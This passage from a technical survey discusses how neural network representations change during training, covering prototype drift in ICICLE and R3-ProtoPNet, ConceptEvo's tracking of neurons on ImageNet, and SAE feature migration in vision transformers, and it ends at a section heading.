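Penalising similarities gives the network more freedom than penalising all changes to its feature vectors. Because of the logarithm, the same change in distance matters much more close to a prototype. If a patch's squared distance grows from 0.01 to 0.06, its similarity falls from 4.6 to 2.9. If the squared distance grows from 1.00 to 1.05, the similarity falls only from 0.69 to 0.67. Patches that look nothing like an old prototype can therefore change to suit the new classes. With four tasks, this version of the penalty gave an accuracy of 0.559, compared with 0.535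 for penalising distances and 0.507 for penalising feature vectors. (These accuracies, like the others below unless noted, are averages over the tasks, and the network is told which task each picture belongs to.)

ICICLE also starts new prototypes near image patches that resemble existing prototypes, since the wing of a new species probably looks somewhat like the wings of known species. This raised accuracy from 0.559 to 0.654. Starting them far from the old prototypes gave only 0.592 and tended to produce prototypes of the background. Changes in the image network also lower the similarities to old prototypes, which biases predictions toward recently learned classes, so after training ICICLE adds a constant to the class scores of each earlier task. This made no difference when the network was told which task an image came from, but when it was not, accuracy on the first task's species rose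 from 0.028 to 0.255.

ICICLE also drops ProtoPNet's last-layer training stage, which would need pictures of the old classes. It fixes each last-layer weight at 1 between a prototype and its own class and at 0 otherwise, so a prototype's influence changes only when its similarity scores change.

The ICICLE paper measured whether explanations lasted by comparing the region each prototype highlighted just after its own task with the region it highlighted after later tasks. An overlap of 1 means the regions are identical. The other methods in the table are plain fine-tuning; elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which restricts changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks; and learning without forgetting (LWF) and learning without memorizing (LWM), which keep the network close to its earlier outputs or internal features.

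| Method | Mean overlap | Accuracy, task known | Accuracy, task unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 0.151 | 0.229 | 0.177 |
| LWF | 0.188 | 0.301 | 0.219 |
| LWM | 0.325 | 0.452 | 0.180 |
| EWC | 0.334 | 0.445 | 0.213 |
| ICICLE | 0.728 | 0.654 | 0.350 |

The accuracies are for four tasks. The high overlap is partly a result of ICICLE's penalty, which directly discourages changes where a prototype responds most. Accuracy is a more independent test, and ICICLE also beat the four alternatives on it. Its accuracy was still far below the 0.858 of a network trained on all the tasks at once, and below the 0.775 of PASS, a continual-learning method without interpretable prototypes. The overlap measure compares regions, so it would miss a prototype that stayed on the wing but changed from responding to its colour to responding to its texture.

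Freezing the image network is the best way to preserve old prototypes. When Rymarczyk and colleagues did this, accuracy on the first task was 0.806, compared with ICICLE's 0.523, but accuracy on later tasks was only 0.455 to 0.517, compared with ICICLE's 0.663 to 0.723. Some drift may therefore be necessary for learning new tasks. *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift* (Si and Qin, 2026) found a similar trade-off in other networks. Directly anchoring an old representation while the network rehearsed earlier material reduced drift but made later tasks harder to learn. The coarse organisation of the classes persisted even as the internal representations drifted, so drift alone does not show that a network has lost what it learned.

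### Drift in class averages

Several papers from 2026 study drift in a simpler kind of prototype, the average feature vector of a class. These averages contain no information about parts such as heads and wings, but they pose the same measurement problem. *Revisiting Prototype Rehearsal for Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2026) defines prototype drift as the gap between a stored average and the true average under the updated network. As in the example with the branch, the stored vector stays fixed while the features around it change. Classification by nearest prototype then becomes biased towards recently learned classes, and the network cannot recompute the averages without the old pictures.

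Researchers who still have the pictures can measure the gap directly. *Two-Way Is Better Than One* (2026) did this on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, divided into ten tasks. After the last task, it compared the stored average of each of the 90 older classes with the class's true average. The paper's own method, which updates the stored averages, left smaller gaps than two earlier methods. Researchers could make an equivalent measurement for part prototypes by saving the patch that each prototype was projected onto and running it through every later checkpoint. The distance between the prototype and the patch's new vector would show how out of date the prototype's picture had become.

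Some of the apparent movement may be noise. *Kalman Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Fault Detection in Combined Cycle Gas Turbines* (Belay, Bernardino and colleagues, 2026) tracked class averages through training, with each average computed from a handful of examples. The averages often followed smooth curves but could also oscillate or diverge, particularly early on, partly because the network was changing and the examples were chosen at random. Belay and colleagues smoothed the paths with a Kalman filter, which combines each new measurement with an estimate based on the earlier ones, and this made classification more stable. A historical record is safer if it also keeps the raw values, since a filter would smooth out a genuine jump from wing to branch too.

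### R3-ProtoPNet: from background to bird

*Improving Prototypical Visual Explanations with Reward Reweighing, Reselection, and Retraining* (2024) includes before-and-after pictures of prototypes. Li, Netzorg and colleagues wanted to repair ProtoPNets in which some prototypes highlighted the background or mixed different body parts. They asked online workers to rate each highlighted region from 1 to 5, mainly by how well it overlapped with the bird, and trained a second network to predict which of two regions people would prefer.

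Their method, R3, uses these predictions to change the prototypes of a trained ProtoPNet. *Reweighing* gradually moves a prototype towards patches with better predicted ratings. *Reselection* replaces a poor prototype with a randomly drawn patch of the same class whose predicted rating is high enough. *Retraining* then adapts the whole network to the new prototypes.

The pictures show the same prototypes before these steps, after the prototypes have changed, and after retraining. Several begin on the background or at the edge of the bird and end on its body. Average activation precision, which measures how much of a prototype's strongest response falls on the bird, rose from 73% to 86% when the prototypes changed and to 87% after retraining.

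Reselection replaced many prototypes instead of moving them from background to bird, so these pictures can't be read as histories of individual prototypes. In the ResNet-34 network, it replaced 349 of 2,000. A replacement keeps its predecessor's number and class but has no other connection to it. Identifying prototypes by their index would therefore make two unrelated patterns look like one prototype that improved. A log should record each replacement as the end of one prototype and the beginning of another.

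The same network's accuracy fell from 78.7% to 58.1% when the prototypes changed, then rose to 80.2% after retraining. The drop shows how closely the rest of the network was fitted to the old prototypes, including those on the background. Li, Netzorg and colleagues interpret the recovery as evidence that the network had been using shortcuts and predicted better without them. Consistent with this, five of the six networks ended up more accurate than before, but all six also received extra training, which may explain part of the gain.

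### When similar vectors do not look similar

People interpret a prototype by looking at its picture, which works only if patches with similar vectors also look similar to people. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, showed that this condition can fail in ProtoPNet. Specially crafted noise and JPEG compression artefacts could each distort its similarity scores, sometimes enough to produce incoherent decisions.

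More recent work has found other mismatches. In two examples in *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025), a ProtoPNet built on a vision transformer responded mostly to areas outside the main object. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) takes prototypes that respond to two visually distinct features, splits each into two copies, and trains each copy on one of the features. An identity rule that expects one successor per prototype would miss one of the copies in a training history.

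A clear picture can also misrepresent a prototype's role. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) trained a network to distinguish handwritten zeros from all other digits. Unlike ProtoPNet, it draws its prototypes with a decoder, a network that turns vectors back into images. One prototype looked like a perfect zero, yet when the researchers converted its last-layer weights into shares, 66% went to "other digits". The twelve test images closest to it were all zeros, and the network classified them correctly, so the rest of the network evidently compensated for this weight. Someone who logged only the picture would have recorded the prototype as evidence for "zero".

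In another experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues fixed the prototypes at random values and trained the network around them. The prototypes still acquired sharp pictures of digits, and the network was about as accurate as one with learned prototypes. Since the prototype vectors had not changed, the pictures came entirely from what the rest of the network had learned.

Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, propose measuring how fragile a prototype's response is by making small changes to each picture's brightness and colour, adding some noise and blur, and applying mild JPEG compression. They record how much the prototype's similarity changes and how far its strongest response moves. Running the same test at every checkpoint would provide a baseline for changes during training. If mild compression moves a prototype's strongest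 response from a bird's wing to the branch, the same move between epochs 10 and 15 is weak evidence that the network has learned something new.

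## ConceptEvo: what single neurons detect as ImageNet training proceeds

ProtoPNet's prototypes exist only in networks designed to contain them. In *ConceptEvo*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2023) instead followed single neurons, which every network has. They studied image classifiers of three designs (VGG, InceptionV3 and the more recent ConvNeXt) trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A neuron here means one channel of a layer. For each picture, it produces an activation map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly it responds at each position. A neuron keeps its index throughout training, so it is easy to find at each checkpoint, but describing what it responds to is harder. One neuron in the study first responded to dark backgrounds, later to circles with a dark eye, and finally to heads with a dark eye. To compare such changes, ConceptEvo gives every neuron at every checkpoint a position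 in one shared space, where neurons that respond to similar pictures lie close together.

### A shared space built from pictures

ConceptEvo builds the space from a *base model*, a well-trained VGG16. It runs about 120,000 ImageNet pictures, a tenth of the training set, through this model and records the ten that activate each neuron most. For each picture, it then lists the neurons that have it in their top ten and samples pairs from the list, so neurons that share more pictures are paired more often.

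Every neuron n gets a vector v_n of 30 numbers, called its embedding. Gradient descent adjusts these vectors to minimise an objective of the kind that produces word embeddings, with neurons in place of words:

J = −Σ [log σ(v_n · v_m) + Σ_r log σ(−v_n · v_r)].

The outer sum runs over the sampled pairs (n, m), and r runs over three random neurons. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The first term adds only 0.13 to J when a pair's vectors have a product of 2, but 2.13 when the product is −2. Minimising J therefore pulls paired neurons together. The random neurons, called negative samples, push vectors apart. Without them, all the neurons could end up with the same long vector, which would make J almost zero and the space useless.

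So far, the space contains only the base model's neurons. To add neurons from other checkpoints and networks, ConceptEvo first gives each picture a position, chosen so that the ten pictures that most excite a base neuron have an average position close to that neuron's own. Pictures that are in no base neuron's top ten get approximate positions. ConceptEvo then places each new neuron at the average position of the ten pictures that excite it most.

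Placing all the neurons of a new checkpoint takes about an hour on one graphics processor. An epoch of ConvNeXt training takes 1.56 hours, so the analysis can keep up with training.

In VGG16, neurons that respond to cars stayed in the same part of ConceptEvo's space at epochs 2, 5 and 207. Two older methods, which analyse each epoch separately, produced maps that flipped, rotated or shifted from epoch to epoch. ConceptEvo's maps are stable partly because the method keeps the pictures in fixed positions. This stability makes the maps easier to compare but isn't evidence that the network's own representation of cars stayed the same.

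### How a change gets its importance score

A neuron can move a long way in this space without affecting any prediction. ConceptEvo therefore has a separate score for how much a neuron's change between two epochs matters to a class. For each picture x of the class, it computes

s(x) = g(x) · Δ(x),

where Δ(x) is the change in the neuron's activation map, and g(x) is the gradient, which measures how fast the class score rises as each entry of the map rises. The product is a directional derivative. It gives the rate at which the class score would rise if the activation map began to move in the direction of the change. The importance score is the share of the class's pictures for which s(x) is positive.

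Suppose that there are only five pictures of bow ties and that each activation map has a single entry. Two neurons might give these results:

| Picture | Neuron A: gradient × change | Neuron B: gradient × change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02 | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.01 |
| 4 | (−0.1) × (−0.1) = 0.01 | (−0.1) × 0.1 = −0.01 |
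| 5 | 1.0 × (−0.5) = −0.50 | 0.2 × (−0.1) = −0.02 |
| Importance score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 2/5 = 0.4 |

Neuron A scores twice as high as neuron B, even though A's products sum to −0.44 and B's to +0.66. The score depends only on the sign of each product, so A's four negligible gains outweigh its one large loss.

ConceptEvo's score has the same form as that of TCAV, an older method that measures how often moving a network's activations towards a human-defined concept, such as stripes, would raise a class score. *α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) points out that values near 0.5, which indicate a neutral influence, are also the least stable, because tiny fluctuations around zero change whether a picture counts as positive. A product of exactly zero counts the same as a negative one, so a neuron that helps a lot on 30% of a class's pictures and is inactive on the rest scores 0.3, which looks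 like a harmful influence.

Schnoor and colleagues replace each vote with a smooth function, Φ(α s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and α sets how sharply the function rises. Large positive products still count as almost 1 and large negative ones as almost 0, but products near zero count as about one half. With α = 10, neuron A would score 0.45 and neuron B 0.67, which reverses their order. They developed this method for TCAV, but it could also be used on changes between epochs.

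Like I2X's coefficients, the score measures the effect of a change, so it can be zero for a neuron the network still relies on.

### What people saw in the groups

To check whether neighbouring neurons respond to similar things, Park and colleagues recruited 260 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk. In each of nine tasks, participants saw six neurons, each illustrated by nine image patches. They selected the neurons that seemed to belong together and named what those had in common. Five of the neurons came from one group, and the sixth was a random intruder. The participants did not know that there might be intruders.

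The researchers compared hand-picked groups with three kinds of groups that a clustering algorithm found in the shared space. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC) to measure how well participants' selections separated group members from intruders. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is what guessing would give. They also measured the similarity of participants' descriptions of the same group, using a language model that gives similar vectors to phrases such as "cars" and "vehicle wheels".

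| Source of the group | Similarity of descriptions |
|---|---|
| All descriptions, regardless of group (baseline) | 0.28 |
| Different models and epochs | 0.38 |
| One model at different epochs | 0.40 |
| The base model | 0.40 |
| Hand-picked | 0.455 |

Groups that mixed neurons from different models and epochs were only slightly less coherent (AUC 0.86) than groups within the base model (0.90). Descriptions of the mixed groups scored 0.10 above the baseline, a little over half the gain for hand-picked groups.

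This is good evidence that the groups make sense to people, though the test was fairly easy. ConceptEvo groups neurons that are most strongly activated by the same images, and participants judged the neurons by those images. A random intruder is also easier to spot than one from a neighbouring group. Participants saw only patches that strongly activated a neuron, so they could not tell whether it also responded more weakly to something else.

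### Undoing the changes

Unlike I2X's regression, ConceptEvo's score has been tested by intervening on the network. Park and colleagues took a later checkpoint, replaced some neurons' activation maps with those from an earlier checkpoint, and measured how much accuracy fell. If a neuron's change had helped the network recognise goldfinches, undoing it should make the network worse at recognising them.

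They chose checkpoints whose training accuracy was closest to 25%, 50% and 75%. For VGG16, these were epochs 5, 21 and 207, which gave two intervals to test. For each interval and class, the procedure was as follows:

1. Sample 128 pictures of the class, about a tenth of the total.
2. Compute every neuron's importance score and rank the neurons within each layer.
3. Divide each layer's ranking into four equal bins, from most to least important.
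4. Undo the changes of all the neurons in one bin of one layer, and measure accuracy at the later checkpoint.
5. Average the loss of accuracy over the layers.

The researchers repeated this five times with new samples and averaged the results over 100 randomly chosen classes. In all three network designs, accuracy fell more when they undid the changes in a more important bin. Undoing a random quarter of the changes reduced accuracy by an amount between the reductions for the two middle bins. Undoing the least important changes sometimes improved accuracy, which suggests that some changes make a particular class harder to recognize, perhaps because they help the network recognize other classes. Accuracy on test pictures followed the same pattern.

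The random quarter is an important control. Undoing changes, like ablation, puts the network into an unfamiliar state, which could lower accuracy by itself. Undoing a random quarter of the changes has the same problem, so the unfamiliar state cannot easily explain why undoing the top bin lowered accuracy more. A stricter control would compare neurons whose activations had changed by similar amounts, in case the top bin contained larger changes.

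The test is better evidence for the ranking of large groups of neurons than for any single neuron's score. Undoing each neuron's change separately would have taken too much computation, so a score of 0.92 for one neuron remains an estimate. A neuron like A in the example could go unnoticed in the top bin if most of the other neurons there were useful.

### Bow ties and the people who wear them

For the class "bow tie", ConceptEvo found that in many important changes in VGG16, neurons went from detecting abstract patterns to detecting hands, necks and faces. One neuron went from orange circles to hands, a change with an importance score of 0.92. Surprised, Park and colleagues looked at the class's pictures and found that over 70% of them show a person wearing a bow tie.

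A hand could count as useful context for a bow tie or as a shortcut, depending partly on the definitions used. *Salient ImageNet* (2021) asked workers whether a network's feature marked the main object, a separate object or the background, and called the feature spurious in the last two cases. By this standard, a hand detector would probably be spurious for "bow tie". *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (2022) extended the count to five features for each of the 1,000 classes. Workers judged 630 of the 5,000 features spurious, and 357 classes had at least one.

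*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (2024) defines spurious correlation more narrowly. A feature that often occurs with a class but doesn't cause it is a *correlated feature*, and the correlation is spurious only when it leads to an error. In one picture, a ski mask and the Alps led a network to answer "ski" although there were no skis.

The narrower definition suits the bow-tie case better, because context can also prevent errors. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022) attributes some of the remaining ImageNet mistakes to too much reliance on context and others to too little. A neck is a sensible clue that knotted fabric is a bow tie and not the ribbon on a present. Relying on that clue becomes a problem if the network misses bow ties that nobody is wearing, or detects them on people with open collars.

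Classifiers have had trouble with similar classes. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (2022) discusses "ties without people" as a blind spot for the class "tie" in COCO, another large photo collection. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning* (2023), a CLIP model relied on babies' faces to recognise pacifiers.

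Blurring faces gives a rough idea of how much ImageNet classifiers depend on them. Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021), in *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, found faces in 17% of all ImageNet pictures and 59% of those in the clothing classes. When they blurred faces only in the test pictures, a VGG16 trained on normal pictures lost 0.7 percentage points of top-5 accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the right class is among the network's five best guesses. When they blurred faces in both training and testing, accuracy fell much more for classes whose objects overlap with faces, such as masks (8.7 points) and harmonicas (8.9 points). However, an average over 1,000 classes doesn't show how much classifiers depend on faces to recognize bow ties, and blurring faces leaves hands and necks visible.

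The score of 0.92 is a reason to doubt the label "hand". If around three quarters of the pictures show a person, a change that helps on 92% of all the pictures must also help on many without one. Either the neuron responds to more than hands, or the change helps only very slightly on many of the pictures. The importance score can't distinguish these explanations.

*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) shows what a decisive test could look like. It collected pictures that contain only the suspected cue. For example, four classifiers labelled pictures of bird feeders with no hummingbird as "hummingbird". A similar test for bow ties would need pictures of people without bow ties and of bow ties without people. Running both sets through every checkpoint would show when the network began to label people without bow ties as "bow tie", or to miss bow ties shown without people. Undoing the changes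 in the hand, neck and face neurons would show whether those neurons were responsible.

### Training runs that went wrong

Park and colleagues also used the shared space to study failures. They trained three networks with learning rates that were too high, so each training step changed the weights too much. The rate was five times the recommended value for VGG16 and ConvNeXt, and 33 times for InceptionV3.

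ConceptEvo measured how diverse the neurons' patterns were by reducing the embeddings to two dimensions, calculating the differential entropy along each, and averaging the two values. Differential entropy measures spread. If all the neurons move twice as far from the centre, it rises by log 2, or about 0.69. It can be negative when the neurons are tightly packed.

| Training run | Epochs | Diversity at those epochs |
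|---|---|---|
| VGG16, normal rate | 0, 5, 21, 207 | 1.10, 1.90, 2.06, 2.09 |
| VGG16, rate too high | 3, 12, 13, 14 | 1.89, 1.48, −1.80, −1.80 |
| ConvNeXt, rate too high | 13, 14, 15, 16 | 1.83, 1.64, 1.59, 1.52 |
| InceptionV3, rate too high | 4, 70, 71, 100 | 1.82, 1.32, 1.54, 1.80 |

In the failed VGG16, diversity fell by 3.28 between epochs 12 and 13, a roughly 27-fold reduction in spread. Almost all the neurons in its last convolutional layer then responded mainly to backgrounds, as did over 30% of those in the failed ConvNeXt. VGG16's diversity did not recover in 40 more epochs of training. InceptionV3's accuracy also collapsed at epoch 70, but it recovered within a few epochs as diversity rose again.

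Park and colleagues suggest using diversity to decide whether to stop a failing run. This is plausible, but their results don't yet provide a rule for when to stop. InceptionV3 recovered from a diversity of 1.32, which is lower than any value listed for the ConvNeXt run that they consider severely damaged. Thresholds would have to be set separately for each design, using many more than three failed runs. Diversity would also have to give a warning that accuracy doesn't. In the VGG16 run, diversity had visibly fallen before accuracy reached zero, but accuracy may already have been falling by then.

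Some of the measured loss of diversity may also come from how ConceptEvo places neurons. If a neuron hardly responds to anything, the ten pictures that activate it most are close to arbitrary, and their average position lies near the middle of the space. A layer full of such neurons would look tightly packed even if they had no pattern in common. This might also be why the normal VGG16 had a diversity of only 1.10 before training. Recording how strongly each neuron responds to its top ten pictures would help to separate neurons that hardly respond from those that had converged on backgrounds.

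The findings on overfitting are weaker. An overfitted network does well on its training pictures but poorly on new ones. The researchers induced overfitting by removing VGG16's dropout layers, which switch off random neurons during training, and by turning off ConvNeXt's weight decay, which keeps weights small. The altered VGG16 reached 99% accuracy on training pictures and 37% on test pictures. Its neurons moved 7% less in the shared space than the normal network's as training accuracy rose from about 25% to 50%, and 39% less as it rose from 50% to 75%. For ConvNeXt, the differences were only about 1% and 5%, small enough that another random seed might remove them. The large VGG16 difference fits the idea that an overfitted network memorises pictures instead of learning new patterns, but it is a single case.

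### Mixed neurons and the choice of base model

Many neurons respond to more than one pattern, and averaging hides this. Suppose the space has two dimensions, with pictures of cats at (0, 4) and pictures of cars at (4, 0). A neuron whose top ten pictures are five cats and five cars gets the position (2, 2), where there may be neither cats nor cars. If one car then replaces one cat, the neuron moves to (2.4, 1.6), which looks like a shift from cats to cars. But the neuron may have changed very little, since a small difference in activation is enough to swap the tenth and eleventh pictures. The top ten also cover only one in 12,000 of the pictures, so a neuron's response to all the others could change while its position stays the same.

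The choice of base model also matters. Like I2X, ConceptEvo takes its fixed vocabulary from a finished network, but in ConceptEvo that network can have a different design from the one under study. Early in training, a neuron might detect diagonal stripes and respond most strongly to pictures of a zebra, a staircase and a striped tie. If the base model places these pictures far apart because it groups images by object, the neuron ends up somewhere between them and looks as if it has no clear pattern. Some of the "abstract" patterns that later turn into birds or dogs may arise this way. Repeating the analysis with a different base model would show which changes depend on that choice.

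Researchers still follow single neurons when they have good reason to. *IRIS* (2026) measured how strongly neurons in the MLP blocks of a large CLIP model prefer lines of a particular orientation. Each of these neurons has a nonlinear function applied to it, which makes its coordinate meaningful. Selectivity matured very early in the earlier layers and declined gradually in later ones. *TopK Language Models* (2025) changes the network's design so that only a few hidden units are active at a time, so researchers can follow the same index across checkpoints and layers. One unit became selective for the word "work" in nearly all layers.

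Most later work in this line replaces neurons with learned features. *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training* (Järve, Khajuria and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features and compares each feature's activations over a whole set of pictures instead of its top ten. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2026) uses crosscoders to follow features in language models. Both approaches lose the neuron's fixed index, but their features should mix fewer patterns. Järve and colleagues warn that SAE features can still be mixtures or split into several related features.

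## Vision transformers and Sparse CLIP: visual features across epochs and layers

The layer where a feature is easiest to detect may change during training, which Järve and colleagues call *feature migration*. For example, a network might detect striped fur most clearly in layer 9 early in training and in layer 6 later. A researcher who followed only layer 9 would see the feature fade and might conclude that the network had dropped it. Järve and colleagues therefore searched for each feature in every layer at many epochs.

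A vision transformer (ViT) cuts a picture into patches, represents each patch by a vector called a token, and updates the tokens layer by layer. An extra vector, the class token, collects information from the patches, and in the standard design the classifier uses its final version. ViT-Tiny, the version used here, has 12 layers, numbered 0 to 11, and 192 numbers per token. One copy, trained for 300 epochs on ImageNet, reached 72.6% accuracy there. A second copy reached 86.4% on Mixed 10, a set of 77,060 training pictures from ImageNet in ten broad classes.

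### Two searches for the same feature

Järve and colleagues trained an SAE on the class tokens for each saved epoch and layer. Each SAE had 960 features, about 32 of which were active per picture. A feature's activation profile is the list of its activations on the test pictures (50,000 for ImageNet). They compared profiles using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the pictures by activation in each profile and correlates the ranks. A score of 1 means that the pictures have the same order in both profiles.

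Suppose that a feature comes from the SAE for epoch 10, layer 9, and we want to know whether it exists at epoch 100, layer 6. There are two ways to search:

- *Fixed SAE:* run the old SAE on the class tokens from epoch 100, layer 6, and correlate the feature's new profile with its old one.
- *Independent SAEs:* correlate the old profile with all 960 features of the SAE trained at epoch 100, layer 6, and keep the highest correlation.

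The final score is the higher of the two results, because each search can miss a feature that is still there. If stripes raise the token's first number at epoch 10 but its second number at epoch 100, the old SAE still reads the first number and misses them. An SAE trained at epoch 100 can find the new direction, but it may not learn a feature for stripes.

### From similarity scores to migration

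Repeating the search everywhere gives a grid of scores for each feature. Here is part of such a grid for an invented feature from epoch 10, layer 9:

| Epoch | Layer 5 | Layer 6 | Layer 7 | Layer 8 | Layer 9 | Layer 10 | Centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 8.0 |
| 60 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 7.0 |
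| 100 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 6.0 |

The 1.0 is the feature compared with itself. Half of the next-highest score, 0.8, is the feature's threshold, so only scores above 0.4 count. The *layer centre* is an average of the layer numbers that remain, with each layer weighted by e raised to the power of its score. At epoch 30, layers 7, 8 and 9 have weights of 1.65, 2.23 and 1.82, so the centre is

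(7 × 1.65 + 8 × 2.23 + 9 × 1.82) / 5.70 ≈ 8.0.

A feature *emerges* at the first of three consecutive checkpoints with a score above the threshold. It *disappears* at the first of five consecutive checkpoints with no score above the threshold, unless it later returns permanently. The researchers used every epoch within about 50 epochs of the feature's origin and every tenth epoch elsewhere. Far from its origin, a feature could therefore be undetectable for 30 epochs without counting as having disappeared.

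Järve and colleagues measure migration by subtracting a feature's average centre over the first 5% of its active epochs from its average centre over the last 5%. They count a difference of more than one layer as migration. The feature in the table has a difference of −3, so it migrates towards earlier layers. A feature is *stable* if it moves by less than half a layer and spends at least 70% of its active time within one layer of its main position.

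Features detectable in many layers at once count as *spread* and can't count as migratory. The weights of two layers can differ by a factor of e at most, so a feature above its threshold in four layers always counts as spread at that epoch. With a threshold of 0.25 instead of 0.4, the feature in the table would be above the threshold in four or five layers at three of the four epochs, and it would count as spread even though its strongest layer still moves from 9 to 6. Transformers also have residual connections, which carry a layer's output forward, so a feature that the network learns to compute in an earlier layer may stay detectable in later ones. The definition would then exclude the kind of reorganisation it is meant to find.

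### Where the features went

Migration towards deeper layers was rare, never affecting more than about 4% of the features from any one epoch and layer. Migration towards earlier layers was more common and happened mostly in the first part of training. Where it was strongest, the average feature moved about 2.5 layers.

The limits of the grid may explain some of the movement. A feature whose centre is at layer 11 can't move deeper, and one whose centre is at layer 0 can't move earlier. A feature's centre need not be at the layer whose SAE supplied it, so even features from layer 0 can move earlier. Just after the first epoch, features from layer 0 moved slightly deeper on average, and those from layer 11 moved earlier. But the limits are symmetrical, so they don't explain why movement towards earlier layers was more common overall.

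An older study of a different kind of network supports the direction of the movement. In *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*, Fel, Béthune and colleagues (2024) took 10,000 features from the second-to-last layer of a ResNet-50 and measured how well linear probes could recover each one from earlier layers. During training, the features that mattered most to the network's decisions became recoverable at earlier layers, which the researchers compare to sedimentation. Because they fit a new probe to each layer, this result doesn't depend on a feature keeping the same direction across layers.

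In the ViT, the class token receives its information from the patch tokens, so striped fur may have been detectable in those of layer 6 throughout training. The feature would appear to migrate from layer 9 to layer 6 even if the network only learned to copy it into the class token at an earlier layer. Järve and colleagues leave the comparison with patch tokens to future work.

More features became stable in the deeper layers, and they did so earlier. One possible reason is that training used layer-wise learning-rate decay with a factor of 0.75, which normally means that each layer's learning rate is 0.75 times that of the next layer. The first layer's rate would then be about 24 times lower than the last layer's, so its features might still be changing when training ended. Training again with the same rate for all layers would test this.

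Some features that appeared in early layers during early epochs remained detectable for much of training, although they moved between layers. Features that appeared in middle and deep layers early in training tended to be short-lived. This fits a network that keeps basic visual patterns and replaces its early versions of more abstract ones, but the measurements don't show what the short-lived features represented.

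Features also became more class-specific. The researchers called a feature class-specific if its activation for the second-highest class was less than half its activation for the highest. A superclass feature responded to a small group of related classes, such as several kinds of dog.

| Epoch of origin | Active features examined | Class-specific | Superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 825 | 8% | 0% |
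| 100 | 959 | 27% | 2% |
| 200 | 1,308 | 31% | 3% |
| 300 | 1,406 | 33% | 3% |

Most of the increase came in the first 100 epochs. Class-specific features did not migrate noticeably more or less than others. The SAE also affects how specific features can become, since a dictionary of 960 features can't give each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes its own. Järve and colleagues suggest this is why deep-layer features responded to many classes on ImageNet but to few on Mixed 10.

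Most migration measures looked similar for the two datasets. The main difference was that migration towards earlier layers was concentrated in the early layers on ImageNet and in the later layers on Mixed 10. The researchers caution that this comparison doesn't isolate dataset size, because the datasets also differ in how fine their classes are and how many test pictures they have. "Early in training" also means different things for the two networks, because with the batch sizes used, an epoch is about 600 steps on ImageNet and 150 on Mixed 10.

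None of these measurements shows whether the network relied on a feature for its answers, because the researchers did not ablate any features. For example, a feature that migrated from layer 9 to layer 6 may or may not have been evidence for the network's answers at either epoch.

### When a frozen dictionary goes stale

The fixed-SAE search assumes that a dictionary from one epoch can still decode the network's activations at another. Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, measured how this assumption fails in two open language models, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained each model on text it had generated, then on text from the resulting model, and so on for five generations. A control copy received the same amount of training on real text. At each generation, they tested the original SAE unchanged and then after fine-tuning it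 on the new activations.

They call the extra error from leaving the SAE unchanged a *staleness penalty*, which is its reconstruction error minus that of a fully adapted dictionary. In a simplified example, the activations are two-dimensional and the dictionary has one direction. The activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along the other, so the best direction is the first axis, and the error is 1. If training rotates the activations by 30 degrees, they are no harder to describe, and an adapted dictionary that rotates with them still has an error of 1. The frozen direction now captures only 7 of the total variance of 10, so its error is 3 and the penalty is 2.

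The real SAEs behaved similarly. Relative to the controls, the unchanged SAEs reconstructed the self-trained models' activations worse with each generation. Fine-tuning the SAEs removed most of the gap, so the failure was mainly in the dictionary. A low fixed-SAE score in the ViT could likewise mean that a feature changed direction, which is why Järve and colleagues also search with independent SAEs.

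But refitting the dictionary doesn't necessarily recover the same features. In Pythia, classifiers that used all the features of a fine-tuned SAE recovered information such as a text's topic about as well as in the control, but classifiers that used only the best one or two features still did worse. The information was still there but had spread over more features. If two new, uncorrelated features equally share a signal that one feature used to carry alone, each might correlate only about 0.7 with the original, and a search for a single successor would show a partial loss.

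In Gemma, the unchanged SAE became slightly worse at layer 5, moderately worse at layer 12 and much worse at layer 19. If the same happened in the ViT, an SAE from epoch 10 would stop detecting features in the deep layers first. The remaining scores would lie in earlier layers, so the centre would move there even if no feature had migrated. For features from the end of training, the bias would instead make the centre appear to move towards deeper layers. Yet most features that Järve and colleagues plotted from epochs 1, 100, 200 and 300 moved towards earlier layers, so staleness is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Computing migration separately for the fixed and the independent scores would show how much staleness contributes.

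Gupte and colleagues studied language models under an unusual kind of training, with one training run per model and condition. Their results show how a frozen dictionary can mislead, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happened in the ViT.

### The best of 960 matches

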